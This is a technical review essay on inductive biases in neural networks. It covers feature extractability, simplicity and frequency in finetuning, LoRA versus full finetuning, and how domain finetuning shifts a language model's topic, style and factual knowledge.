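Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *The Density of Thought*, separated frequency from complexity in an artificial language with 67 words. They measured a sentence's complexity by its depth, the number of levels in its grammatical structure, which ranged from 2 to 8. They trained four small models, with 2 to 50 million parameters, on three collections of sentences that differed only in how common each depth was. The table gives averages over the four models. The error is the distance between the learned and true distributions of depth. A positive bias means the models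 gave complex sentences too much probability.

| Training data | Error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| All depths equally common | 0.0038 | +0.094 |
| Deepest sentences four times as common as shallowest | 0.0409 | −0.50 |
| Shallowest sentences four times as common as deepest | 0.0967 | +0.77 |

When all depths were equally common, the models slightly favoured complex sentences, the opposite of a simplicity bias. They also learned the distribution weighted towards complex sentences more accurately than the one weighted towards simple sentences. Kalhan and colleagues conclude that models have an intrinsic preference for complexity. But the bias reversed towards simple sentences when complex sentences were the most common. One could also say that the models made both uneven distributions too even, with a small additional tilt towards complex sentences.

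These measurements show how much probability the models gave to each depth, but they don't show which sentences the models learned first. A model might learn the grammar of shallow sentences early in training and still produce slightly too many deep ones. To test the order, researchers could save checkpoints from all three training runs and record when each model's predictions become accurate at each depth. If simplicity determines the order, the models should learn shallow sentences first in all three runs, whereas if frequency does, they should learn deep sentences first when those are the most common.

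Biderman and colleagues also discuss OpenFold, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins and seems to learn one spatial dimension at a time. Its early predictions are close to the best possible projections of its final ones into fewer dimensions. Such projections keep the directions with the most variation, so this looks more like the linear network, which learns the strongest signal first. Neither frequency nor simplicity is the obvious explanation in this case.

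### From order to cause

Even if networks always learned one ability before another, that would not show that learning the first helps them learn the second. The second could depend on the first, or it could be rarer in the data and would have appeared later anyway. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change when the first ability appears and see whether the timing of the second also changes.

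Biderman and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues, who noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax shortly before their grammar improves. Chen and colleagues then changed when this representation formed and confirmed that it caused the improvement.

A network may also keep something it learned early without needing it. For example, some neurons in image classifiers respond to only one class. According to studies that Biderman and colleagues cite, these neurons are left over from early training and make the finished network worse. Chang and Bergen had to remove the bigram subnetwork to rule out that it was also an unneeded leftover.

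## Finetuning experiments with two competing features

In 2019, McCoy and colleagues finetuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found that it wrongly classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. But in a tenth of the training examples with this kind of overlap, the second sentence did not follow from the first, and small classifiers could predict who did what from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy. BERT therefore had a better feature available, and the training data contained some evidence for using it.

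Shah and colleagues trained their networks, which ignored complex features, from random weights. To study pretrained models, researchers finetune them on data in which two features agree, then test them on data in which the features disagree. Finetuning alone can't determine which feature the model will use. According to *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), the updates mix what makes a task learnable with whatever happens to correlate with it. Which feature the model uses must therefore depend on the pretrained model and on how training changes it.

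### Surface features against linguistic ones

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran this test on RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT. They paired four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 tasks. In one task, every positive training sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and "the" before "a", while the negative sentences had neither property. Each test sentence had only one of these properties.

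To find out how pretraining affects the choice, they pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The thirteenth model was the public RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion words. They finetuned each model 267 times, or 3,471 runs in total. Some runs were controls with a single feature, to check that the model could learn it. In others, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences showed that the linguistic feature, not the other one, determined the label.

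| Words of pretraining | Share of tie-breaking examples at which the linguistic feature took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Partly, with none |

Without tie-breaking examples, only RoBERTa-base used the linguistic features with any regularity, and it still used the surface features much of the time. But most of the models passed most of the controls. Those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on only two features, one of which was whether a sentence contains an adjective. The models could therefore learn linguistic features long before they started using them by default, somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining. That range is uncertain because only one model was pretrained on 30 billion words, and its pretraining text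 was also more varied than that of the others.

Some surface features influenced the models much more than others. Most models used the linguistic feature rather than sentence length, even with no tie-breaking examples, but title case had a strong influence. A short program can compute either surface feature. A likely reason for the difference is that capital letters change the tokens a model receives, whereas the model has to compute sentence length.

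### Measuring how easily a model yields a feature

Accuracy in the controls was close to its maximum for most features, so it could not show which ones were easier to learn. Description length probing, introduced in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, is more sensitive. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a model's representations of some sentences, but only the sender has the labels. The sender's goal is to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible.

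1. The sender transmits a small first block of labels directly, at one bit per yes-or-no label.
2. Both sides train the same classifier on those labels, using the same random seed, so they end up with identical copies.
3. The sender uses the classifier to encode the next, larger block. A label to which the classifier gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. Both sides retrain the classifier on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat the process until none are left.

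The total number of bits is the description length. The sender doesn't have to transmit the classifier, because the receiver can rebuild it, but a feature that takes many examples to learn still requires more bits.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels, in blocks of 10, 90 and 900. For an easy feature, the classifier might give the right label a probability of 0.9 after the first block and 0.99 after the second. The total is then 10 + 90 × 0.152 + 900 × 0.0145, or about 37 bits. For a harder feature with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the total is about 213 bits. A classifier trained on all 1,000 labels might be equally accurate for both features, in which case accuracy would not reveal the difference.

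*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* gives a clear example. A classifier was trained to read parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model, and, for comparison, to predict a random tag given to each word. On the lowest layer, its accuracy was higher on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302,000 bits to transmit, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. Description length can also be calculated by explicitly counting the bits in the classifier's weights. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the block-by-block method gives much tighter estimates, which also match generalisation better.

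### Extractability against evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, used description length to explain failures like BERT's. In their experiments, the target feature always determines the label, and the spurious feature usually accompanies the target. They predicted that a model's reliance on the target depends on the target's relative extractability and on the evidence. Relative extractability is the description length of the spurious feature divided by that of the target, so a value above 1 means that the target is easier to extract. Evidence is the share of training examples that have the spurious feature without the target, which are counterexamples to predicting the label from the spurious feature.

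The first tests used a small recurrent network with no pretraining. The inputs were sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was that the sequence contained a 2, with a description length of about 400 bits. When the target feature was that the sequence contained a 1, at about 300 bits, the network learned to use it with 0.1% counterexamples. When the target was that the first and last numbers matched, at about 398,000 bits, the network failed even when a large share of the examples were counterexamples. That figure is more than it would take to send the 200,000 labels directly, because classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfitted and made confident mistakes on the later ones. It can be used to rank the features, but it is a poor estimate of their true complexity.

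They then finetuned BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, all from 2018 or 2019, to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They generated 20 pairs of features from templates. In one pair, "ever" needs a negation in the right position, as in "No student who was wrong ever resigned". The spurious feature was a negative word anywhere in the sentence, which the ungrammatical "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" also has.

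For each pair, they increased the share of counterexamples from zero to 50% in seven steps and recorded the smallest share at which the model became almost perfect. The easier the target was to extract compared with the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation between the target's relative extractability and the smallest share needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was the easier of the two to extract, models often used it without any counterexamples.

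Most of the predictive power seems to come from the spurious feature. Its description length alone correlated with the evidence needed at −0.71 for BERT and −0.73 for RoBERTa, almost as strongly as the ratio did. For the target feature's description length alone, the correlations were only 0.44 and 0.14. With 20 pairs, this difference may reflect which features the templates happened to produce.

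Lovering and colleagues let all of the model's parameters change while measuring description length. Their measure of extractability therefore reflects how quickly the model learned each feature when finetuned on it alone, which is not quite a property of the pretrained representations. Their result still suggests that the order of learning, measured one feature at a time, helps predict which feature a model will rely on when the features compete. Marty and colleagues found something similar in small untrained networks, where separate learning curves predicted which feature the networks would rely on.

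Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that extractability causes reliance. They suggest testing this by using an extra round of training to make a feature easier to extract, then repeating the experiment. They also conclude that finetuning may not get a model to use a feature that is too hard to extract after pretraining, even if the model can learn that feature in isolation. On this view, a probe measures a model's biases as well as its knowledge, an idea that *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) develops further.

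### Reinforcement learning

Many language models are further finetuned with reinforcement learning. The model produces its own text, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test in this setting. They used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train GPT-2 to continue film reviews. If the prompt had the target feature, a positive continuation earned a high reward. Otherwise, a negative continuation did. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating.

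With the most extractable targets, the model earned high rewards on prompts that had only the spurious feature, whatever the share of counterexamples in training. On three tasks with successively harder targets, the model needed 1% counterexamples for a task based on the words "film" and "movie", 5% for the rating task, and 50% for a task that involved counting spaces.

The 50% figure probably overstates what the model learned. When only the spurious feature is present, the right response is a negative continuation, so a model that always writes negative text gets a high reward on those prompts without learning the target feature. Cruz and colleagues suggest that this happened in the space-counting task, because the reward fell sharply on prompts with both features. Results on prompts with only the target feature were mixed, and the analysis left out runs in which training had not converged.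 The experiments therefore support the link between extractability and evidence, but they don't show that enough counterexamples will teach a model a hard feature.

### How pretraining changes the cost of a feature

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason why pretraining would have this effect. They analyse diagonal linear networks, in which each input feature has its own pair of weights and its coefficient is essentially their product. After pretraining, they reset the output weights and keep what the first layer has learned. The network's output is therefore zero when finetuning begins, but its first-layer weights are larger for the features that were useful in pretraining.

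If many combinations of coefficients fit the finetuning data, gradient descent finds the one with the smallest total penalty. The penalty on a feature with coefficient β is

q(β) = (√k/4) × [1 − √(1 + 4β²/k) + (2β/√k) arcsinh(2β/√k)],

where pretraining determines k separately for each feature. With β = 1, the penalty is about 1.37 for k = 0.01 and 0.05 for k = 100. A feature to which pretraining gave the larger k is therefore about 27 times cheaper to use.

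The value of k depends on the coefficient b that the feature had at the end of pretraining:

√k = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + b²/c²)) + γ².

Here c is the scale of the weights before pretraining, λ compares the sizes of the two layers' initial weights, and γ is the value the output weights are reset to. If c = 0.025, λ = 0 and γ = 0, then k is 0.01 for a feature that pretraining did not use (b = 0) and about 100 for a feature with b = 5.

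The formula also predicts how finetuning divides weight between two features that always have the same value in the finetuning data. Only the sum of their coefficients affects the fit, and minimising the penalty divides that sum in proportion to √k. In this example, the familiar feature gets 99% of the weight. This preference comes entirely from pretraining, because each feature is a single input with a single coefficient, so neither is simpler than the other.

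Pretraining loses most of this influence under several conditions:

- If c or γ is large, k is large for every feature. With γ = 10 in the example above, the familiar feature is only about 1.1 times cheaper, and its share of the weight in a tie falls to 52%.
- If the first layer starts out much smaller than the output layer (λ close to −1) and γ is small, the penalties on all features become nearly equal. Pretraining can still break an exact tie, but it has little effect when one feature needs a smaller coefficient than the other.
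- If pretraining used neither feature, they have the same k.
- If there was too little pretraining data, the network learned its coefficients too poorly for them to be much help.

Anguita and colleagues also prove that a network can't both fully reuse pretrained features and have the strongest possible preference for solutions with few features. When the new task needs only some of the pretrained features, a compromise between the two works best.

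They tested how the starting weights affect finetuning in a ResNet-18. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, finetuned it on the other two, and repeated this with 50 random splits. Smaller weights in the early layers, smaller weights overall and a smaller output layer all improved generalisation, broadly as predicted. These tests did not control how many features the two tasks shared. The theory also describes models whose output weights are reset before finetuning, as happens when people attach a new classifier. Domain finetuning normally keeps a language model's output layer, so the formula can't be applied to it directly.

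### Full finetuning and LoRA

The method of finetuning may also affect which feature the model favours. A 2026 workshop paper, *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning*, reports that full finetuning has a strong simplicity bias on every task, while LoRA consistently shows a "similarity bias" towards features that were already common in the pretraining data. If this finding generalises, researchers who use LoRA to limit capacity may also be changing which kinds of feature the model favours.

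Other comparisons give partly similar results. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) finds a difference between the two methods even when the models perform equally well on the new task, whereas the smaller shift in token predictions that He and colleagues describe for LoRA could simply mean that LoRA learns less. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* attributes LoRA's success to updates that stay small and aligned with the structure of the pretrained model, and finds that performance declines when training exceeds a certain effective rank.

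*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA adds strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, to the weight matrices, and that full finetuning does not. This would not be expected if LoRA only strengthened existing features. But a new direction in a weight matrix is not necessarily a new feature of the input. It could also connect existing features to a different output, so this result may be compatible with the earlier finding.

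### Training the last layer first

Linear probing keeps pretrained features intact by freezing them and training only a final linear layer. Another method trains that layer first and then finetunes the whole network, so that the large early errors do not disturb the features. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) compared both methods with full finetuning on three image datasets. Each table cell gives accuracy in per cent, first on new images of the same kind and then on images from a different source.

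| Dataset | Linear probe | Full finetuning | Probe, then finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.4 / 81.9 | 95.4 / 89.6 | 94.4 / 87.8 |
| DomainNet sketches | 89.1 / 80.1 | 76.1 / 45.2 | 89.9 / 79.9 |
| Living17 | 95.2 / 81.2 | 95.2 / 71.7 | 96.4 / 82.6 |

The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which includes Living17, so it already had useful features, and full finetuning damaged them. On CIFAR-10, the features needed to change more, and full finetuning did best. On the sketches, full finetuning fitted the training images well but did badly even on new sketches. Trivedi and colleagues suggest it had learned shortcuts, although ordinary overfitting would produce the same results.

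The experiments tested for simplicity bias with pairs of images like those of Shah and colleagues. Each pair combined a CIFAR-10 photograph, which determined the label, with a handwritten digit that matched the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time. All three methods were susceptible to relying on the digit, so keeping pretrained features intact doesn't guarantee that the final layer will use the right ones. Making the linear probe more robust, for instance by training it on perturbed inputs or averaging several probes, reduced the problem somewhat.

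### Simple relative to what the model already represents

The RoBERTa experiments are the most direct evidence that the ranking of features depends on more than the features themselves. On the same 20 tasks, models shifted from surface features towards linguistic ones as the amount of pretraining grew. Whether a verb ends in "-ing" in a particular grammatical position is a complicated property of a string of words, but it can be easy to learn for a model that already represents grammar. As with parity, a feature's simplicity after pretraining depends largely on what the model already represents.

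A model's preference for a feature does not depend only on how familiar the feature is from pretraining. RoBERTa-base still tended to use title case after pretraining on 30 billion words, and extractability also predicted the behaviour of a recurrent network that had no pretraining. Researchers would have to compare a simple feature that is rare in the pretraining data with a complex one that is common to separate the effects of familiarity and simplicity.

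A familiar feature can even be slow to improve. Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026), in *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, study a model whose task depends on a single direction in the input. Pretraining has already supplied a fraction μ of that direction, and LoRA has to find the rest, starting from a tiny random correction. The closer μ is to 1, the smaller the remaining error and the weaker the training signal. In the linear version of their model, the correction initially grows at a rate proportional to

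√(1 + 4(1 − μ)²) − 1,

which is about 21 times smaller for μ = 0.9 than for μ = 0.5. The model with more pretraining starts with a much lower error but then takes longer to improve on it.

They also tested vision transformers and found that later pretraining checkpoints could be more accurate on the original task yet do worse on the new one after LoRA finetuning. The tasks in those tests, such as handwritten characters followed by pictures of clothes, had little in common, so the tests do not directly confirm the result for well-matched tasks.

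## Topic, style and facts in finetuning on a specialist corpus

The finetuning experiments in the previous section used labeled examples with two competing features that could predict the label. Domain finetuning has no labels, and a model can lower its loss on a specialist text by learning the text's topic, its style or the facts it reports. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, tried to measure how much each of these contributes.

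### Changing one factor at a time

Zhang and Wu assume that a document x is mainly the result of its topic, its facts and its style, and write its probability as

p(x) = p(topic) × p(facts | topic) × p(style | topic).

The formula treats facts and style as independent for any given topic. This is an approximation, and Zhang and Wu point out that terminology, for example, belongs to both content and style.

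Suppose two documents have the same topic and the same facts, but document A is academic in style and document B is casual. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the first two factors:

p(A) / p(B) = p(academic | topic) / p(casual | topic).

The logarithm of this likelihood ratio is the difference between the model's losses on the two documents. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of peculiarities in individual documents.

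Such pairs are rare in existing text, so Zhang and Wu had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) make them by rewriting 1,000 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and 1,000 documents from C4, a large collection of web text. Each rewrite changed a single factor. For example, one abstract reports how 148 people with transplanted kidneys responded to a COVID-19 vaccine. The topic rewrite describes 148 artists who experiment with grayscale. In the factual rewrite, the patients have "brain-pancreas" grafts and receive a DNA vaccine against HIV. The style rewrites are a casual version and a rap. Human annotators checked 100 rewrites of each kind and judged that 93 to 100 of each followed the instructions.

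The table gives the perplexity of each kind of text under Llama 2 13B before finetuning. The last column is the natural log of the rewrite's perplexity minus the natural log of the original's, in nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Text | Perplexity | Advantage of the original |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed, original | 5.66 | – |
| PubMed, topic changed | 9.04 | 0.47 |
| PubMed, facts changed | 9.29 | 0.50 |
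| PubMed, casual style | 6.20 | 0.09 |
| PubMed, rap | 8.13 | 0.36 |
| C4, original | 6.68 | – |
| C4, topic changed to biomedical | 7.38 | 0.10 |
| C4, facts changed | 13.03 | 0.67 |
| C4, academic style | 6.80 | 0.02 |

For the casual rewrites, ln 6.20 − ln 5.66 = 1.82 − 1.73 = 0.09, so the model starts with a slight bias toward the academic style.

These starting values are poor estimates of the model's priors. If they measured the model's prior for biomedical topics, the two collections should roughly agree, but biomedical topics are ahead by 0.47 nats per token on the PubMed documents and behind by 0.10 on the C4 documents. In both cases the model assigns higher probability to the originals, probably because the rewrites are less coherent. The study of artists, for example, keeps the structure and percentages of a vaccine trial, and some of its painters are "pre-immunized to grayscale".

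The rewrites also differ in length. The kidney abstract has about 200 words, and its casual version has more than 300. Suppose the original has 300 tokens and the casual version 450. At the average losses above, the original has a log-probability of −520 and the casual version −821, a difference of 301 nats. The per-token difference of 0.09 accounts for only 27 nats over 300 tokens. Most of the difference therefore comes from the extra tokens, which a per-token average ignores. The average is also biased, because casual filler such as "here's the deal" is easy to predict and lowers the perplexity.

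Zhang and Wu mostly report how the ratios change during finetuning, which is safer because any fixed disadvantage of the rewrites cancels out. A disadvantage that changes with training would still affect the results.

### What changed during finetuning

They finetuned GPT-2 XL (2019) and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 (2023) on up to a million PubMed abstracts, which is less than a billion tokens. For each model, they chose the learning rate that gave the lowest perplexity on held-out abstracts.

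The models moved strongly towards biomedical topics and academic style. Rap lost more probability than casual prose, which is closer to the style of an abstract. Most of the ratios rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of abstracts, so going from 1,000 abstracts to 10,000 changed them about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. The shift towards biomedical topics was about the same whatever the style of the test documents, and the shift towards academic style was about the same whatever their topic, except after very little training. The ratio of true to altered facts rose much more slowly.

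Zhang and Wu removed one factor at a time to find out what accounted for the fall in loss on PubMed. For example, if finetuning lowered the loss by 0.30 on ordinary abstracts but by only 0.10 on abstracts with a different topic, they would attribute the difference of 0.20 to the topic. By this method, topic and style accounted for most of the improvement on PubMed and most of the deterioration on C4. Facts accounted for a small share of each, and that share grew steadily with more training.

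The method favours topic in two ways. Changing a document's topic also replaces all its facts, so part of what the model has learned about biomedical facts counts towards topic. The loss is also an average over all tokens, and few tokens state facts. If one token in twenty states a fact and the model improves by one nat on each, the average loss falls by 0.05 nats. Learning a style that improves every token by 0.05 nats would lower the average by the same amount. The small contribution of facts therefore doesn't mean the model learned little about them.

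Results for two other kinds of text were similar. Zhang and Wu finetuned Llama 2 7B on up to a million US court opinions, and separately on up to a million Amazon reviews of car products. Both times the topic ratio rose much faster than the factual one. Style shifted less with the reviews, which Zhang and Wu attribute to customers' more varied writing.

### The first ten tokens and the rest

The topic and style shifts were largest in the first ten tokens of a document, and the models learned these early shifts from only 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. After the hundredth token, the shifts were much smaller but kept growing with more data. The factual ratio changed more evenly across the document.

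A change of prior would produce a strong effect at the beginning of a document, because a model can only guess the topic before the first word but hardly needs to guess after "myeloid sarcoma". An ideal model might assign a 2% probability to a new text being biomedical before finetuning and close to 100% after. If nothing else about the model changes, its total loss on a biomedical document can fall by at most ln(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats. Most of that drop would occur on the first few tokens. Averaged over a document of 300 tokens, it is 0.013 nats per token.

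The weaker shifts beyond the hundredth token must therefore have another source. The model may have learned many patterns in how biomedical abstracts continue, including their vocabulary and stock phrases, rather than a single prior. Or finetuning may have given the model a constant bias towards biomedical words that persists even after the text has made its topic clear. Zhang and Wu count both as topic and style bias. Because a document has so many later tokens, these weaker shifts make up a considerable part of the total change.

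Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, tested whether a constant bias towards certain tokens explains why finetuned models get worse at predicting web text. For 14 pairs of models, mostly a base model and a version with further training, Yang fitted a fixed bonus or penalty for each of the 4,096 most frequent tokens and measured how much of the lost performance this recovered. These adjustments recovered just under 10% at best. They recovered less than 1% for the two models that had lost the most, which were Qwen2.5 models with further pretraining on mathematics that had lost 0.485 and 0.796 nats per token.

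Fixed bonuses only crudely approximate a topic prior, whose influence should fade as a text goes on. But a topic prior can't explain losses this large either. At 0.485 nats per token, a 500-token web page loses about 240 nats, so the prior probability of web text would have to fall by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁵. These models had far more training than Zhang and Wu's, which may be why their losses are so much larger.

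Newer models also develop a bias towards their new domain early in finetuning. In *The Illusion of Expertise*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images, on biomedical material for 10,000 steps. They subtracted the original model's internal activations from the finetuned model's and averaged the difference over many inputs. This average, which they call a trace, hardly depended on the image and was about as strong when the image was blank. The model's sensitivity to the image stopped falling within about 1,000 steps, but the trace kept growing to more than twice its size at that point.

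### Learning rate, rank and mixed data

With higher learning rates, the topic and style shifts grew with no sign of levelling off, while the factual ratio stayed about the same. Zhang and Wu conclude that a low learning rate might be enough for learning facts and would do less damage. In line with this, *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes a schedule that lowers the learning rate whenever the loss on a batch is high. The schedule reduced forgetting by 93% on average and matched ordinary finetuning on the new tasks.

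Zhang and Wu varied capacity by finetuning Llama 2 7B with LoRA at different ranks. Ranks 8, 2 and 1 left 0.3%, 0.07% and 0.04% of the parameters trainable. Even at the lowest capacity, LoRA shifted topic and style about as much as full finetuning did, but it taught the model facts much less well when there were many training documents. The paper also gives the lowest share of trainable parameters as 0.02%, which is inconsistent with its figure of 0.04% for rank 1, the lowest possible rank. On either figure, LoRA trained more than a million parameters.

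The comparison between LoRA and full finetuning varies the learning rate as well as capacity. The rate was 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for full finetuning, about 33 times lower. These rates are not directly comparable, because a step of a given size affects the weights differently in each method. But Zhang and Wu's results show that topic and style shifts grow with the learning rate, so a higher rate may have helped LoRA match full finetuning on them. The learning rate is less likely to explain the poor learning of facts, which hardly changed with it.

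LoRA also usually leaves the model's output layer frozen. In experiments on Korean text, *A Deafening Silence* (2026) compared rank-16 adapters with and without a trainable output layer and found a 23-fold difference in forgetting. Freezing the output layer without using an adapter did not prevent forgetting, so the low rank mattered too. Differences between LoRA and full finetuning therefore do not come from capacity alone. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2025) found that LoRA at standard ranks learned substantially less programming and mathematics than full finetuning but preserved more of the model's other abilities.

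Zhang and Wu also mixed Wikipedia articles into the abstracts. This reduced the topic and style shifts without harming the learning of facts. The reduction was limited, and adding more Wikipedia text increased it only modestly. Later results vary on how much mixing helps. Zeng and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed and made half of it general, which lowered the excess insensitivity to images by about 20% and the size of the trace by about 5%.

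Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, saw a much larger effect in language models finetuned on synthetic documents about a single false claim, such as bad advice on baking cakes. Adding one general document for every ten synthetic ones was enough to weaken the trace in the activation differences considerably. In Llama 3.2 1B the trace almost disappeared, but the model also learned the false claim less well. Unlike Zeng and colleagues, they added the general text on top of the original data. Their synthetic documents were also much more alike than those in a real specialist corpus, so a little variety may have had more effect.

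### Likelihood and ability

Zhang and Wu finetuned Llama 2 7B on a million abstracts, then tested it on three multiple-choice benchmarks to see whether its higher loss on web text came with a decline in ability. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects. The table shows accuracy in per cent, measured with no worked examples in the prompt.

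| Learning rate | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 76.0 | 46.2 | 42.6 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ (the tuned value) | 76.5 | 46.0 | 42.2 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 75.7 | 44.4 | 40.5 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 73.9 | 41.7 | 37.3 |

At the tuned learning rate, finetuning strongly shifted the model's topic and style priors but left its abilities almost intact, so its higher loss on C4 came mostly from the shift in priors. At the highest rate, the model lost more than five points on MMLU. Zhang and Wu note that this loss of ability occurs alongside larger biases, but a higher learning rate also moves every weight further, so the biases need not be the cause.

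The gains in medical knowledge were small. Average accuracy on six clinical and biological subjects in MMLU rose from 47.1% to 48.7% after finetuning on a million abstracts. The largest gain was in medical genetics, where the model answered three more of the 100 questions correctly. Zhang and Wu plotted average accuracy next to the factual ratio and found that the two curves had similar shapes. This gives some support for using the ratio as a measure of knowledge, but with so few training sizes and such small gains, almost any quantity that rises with training would produce a similar curve.

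The factual ratio also measures a limited kind of knowledge. The altered abstracts swap biomedical terms and keep the numbers, so a model can often spot the false version without knowing the study's result, using general knowledge such as the fact that surgeons do not transplant brains. If an abstract was not in the training data, its specific findings may appear nowhere in that data, which would limit how far the ratio could rise however well the model learned.

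### Are topic and style simple features?

Zhang and Wu conclude that models learn topic and style in finetuning as they learn simple features, and facts as they learn complex ones. Their evidence addresses two of the three claims from the first section: the models learned topic and style sooner, and with fewer trainable parameters. It does not address the third, reliance. Accounting for a large share of the change in loss is not the same as reliance, and nobody scrambled a document's topic to see whether the model then made better use of its facts.

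Other differences between topic and facts could produce the same two results, most obviously familiarity, which Zhang and Wu mention. Llama 2 had already learned from academic and medical text in pretraining. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) found that medical finetuning alters only a small part of a model's representational subspaces, which would fit either a simple feature or a familiar one. Zhang and Wu used only styles and topics that the models had already learned, so their results can't distinguish simplicity from familiarity.

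The topic also appears far more often than any one fact. In 10,000 abstracts, a model sees 10,000 examples of the biomedical topic and perhaps a handful that mention a particular enzyme. As in the two-layer linear network, frequency alone could make it learn the topic sooner. The work of Minder and colleagues supports this reading. They argue that a model can lower its loss on every document at once by permanently encoding whatever the documents have in common. When they replaced the finetuned model's activations along the direction of the trace with those of the original model, the loss rose on the finetuning documents, but it fell on unrelated text in two of the three models they tested. They also found that training data without a shared concept leaves a weaker trace. Their explanation applies to complex concepts as well as simple ones, as long as the concept is constant across the documents.

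The capacity result has a similar problem, because it compares one topic with a very large number of facts. Storing 100,000 facts takes more parameters than storing one preference, even if each fact is as simple as the preference. Low-rank finetuning hindered the learning of facts mainly when there were many training documents, as one would expect if the adapter was running out of room for more facts. If each fact were complex in itself, a small adapter should hinder the learning of even a few.

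The results show that it takes little finetuning to shift a pretrained model's topic and style, but not that an individual fact is a more complex feature than a style.

### Two proposals for learning facts without the bias

Zhang and Wu end with two untested ideas. Since the models learn much of the bias on the first few tokens, one could leave those tokens out of the loss. Since a small adapter is enough to learn the bias, one could also train such an adapter and subtract its weights from those of a fully finetuned model. This might remove the bias and keep the facts.

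*Conditional Language Learning with Context* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024), a follow-up by the same two researchers and a colleague, comes closest to the first idea. The researchers put a sentence such as "Following is an excerpt from a medical textbook" before every training document and computed the loss on all of the document's tokens but not on the added sentence. If c is the added sentence and x the document, the model learns p(x | c) and doesn't need to raise the prior probability of medical text, because c already indicates that the text is medical. After training, they used the model without the sentence.

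They finetuned Llama 2 on 18 medical textbooks totaling 25.7 million tokens. Ordinary finetuning made the model much more likely to complete "The text is about" with a medical topic and raised its loss on the first tokens of web text. Finetuning with the added sentence left both almost unchanged, yet beyond about the hundredth token it lowered the loss on the textbooks as much as ordinary finetuning did. In separate tests on an anatomy textbook and on Wikipedia passages, models finetuned either way answered questions about the material roughly equally well.

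A string of random characters worked almost as well as the informative sentence, evidently because the model had learned to expect medical text after that string. It still learned the topic of the corpus, but tied it to a cue that never appears in normal use. This suggests a weakness in the original proposal to leave the first tokens out of the loss. If nothing preceded those tokens, the model would have no such cue, and the weaker biases on later tokens would remain. It would also learn less from the openings of documents, which can state facts too.

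Keeping the topic prior stable did little to prevent forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 7B on 13 medical textbooks one after another, its accuracy on questions about earlier books had fallen by an average of 2.5 percentage points by the end. The drop was 2.3 points with an added sentence naming the subject and 2.1 points with a prefix optimised for each book, so most of the forgetting must have had some other cause.

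The experiments closest to the second proposal subtract something other than a language model's topic adapter. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (2025) trains an adapter to predict a sensitive attribute, then subtracts a scaled version of that adapter from the pretrained model before finetuning the model on the intended task. This reverses the order Zhang and Wu had in mind, and the method requires labels for the unwanted attribute.

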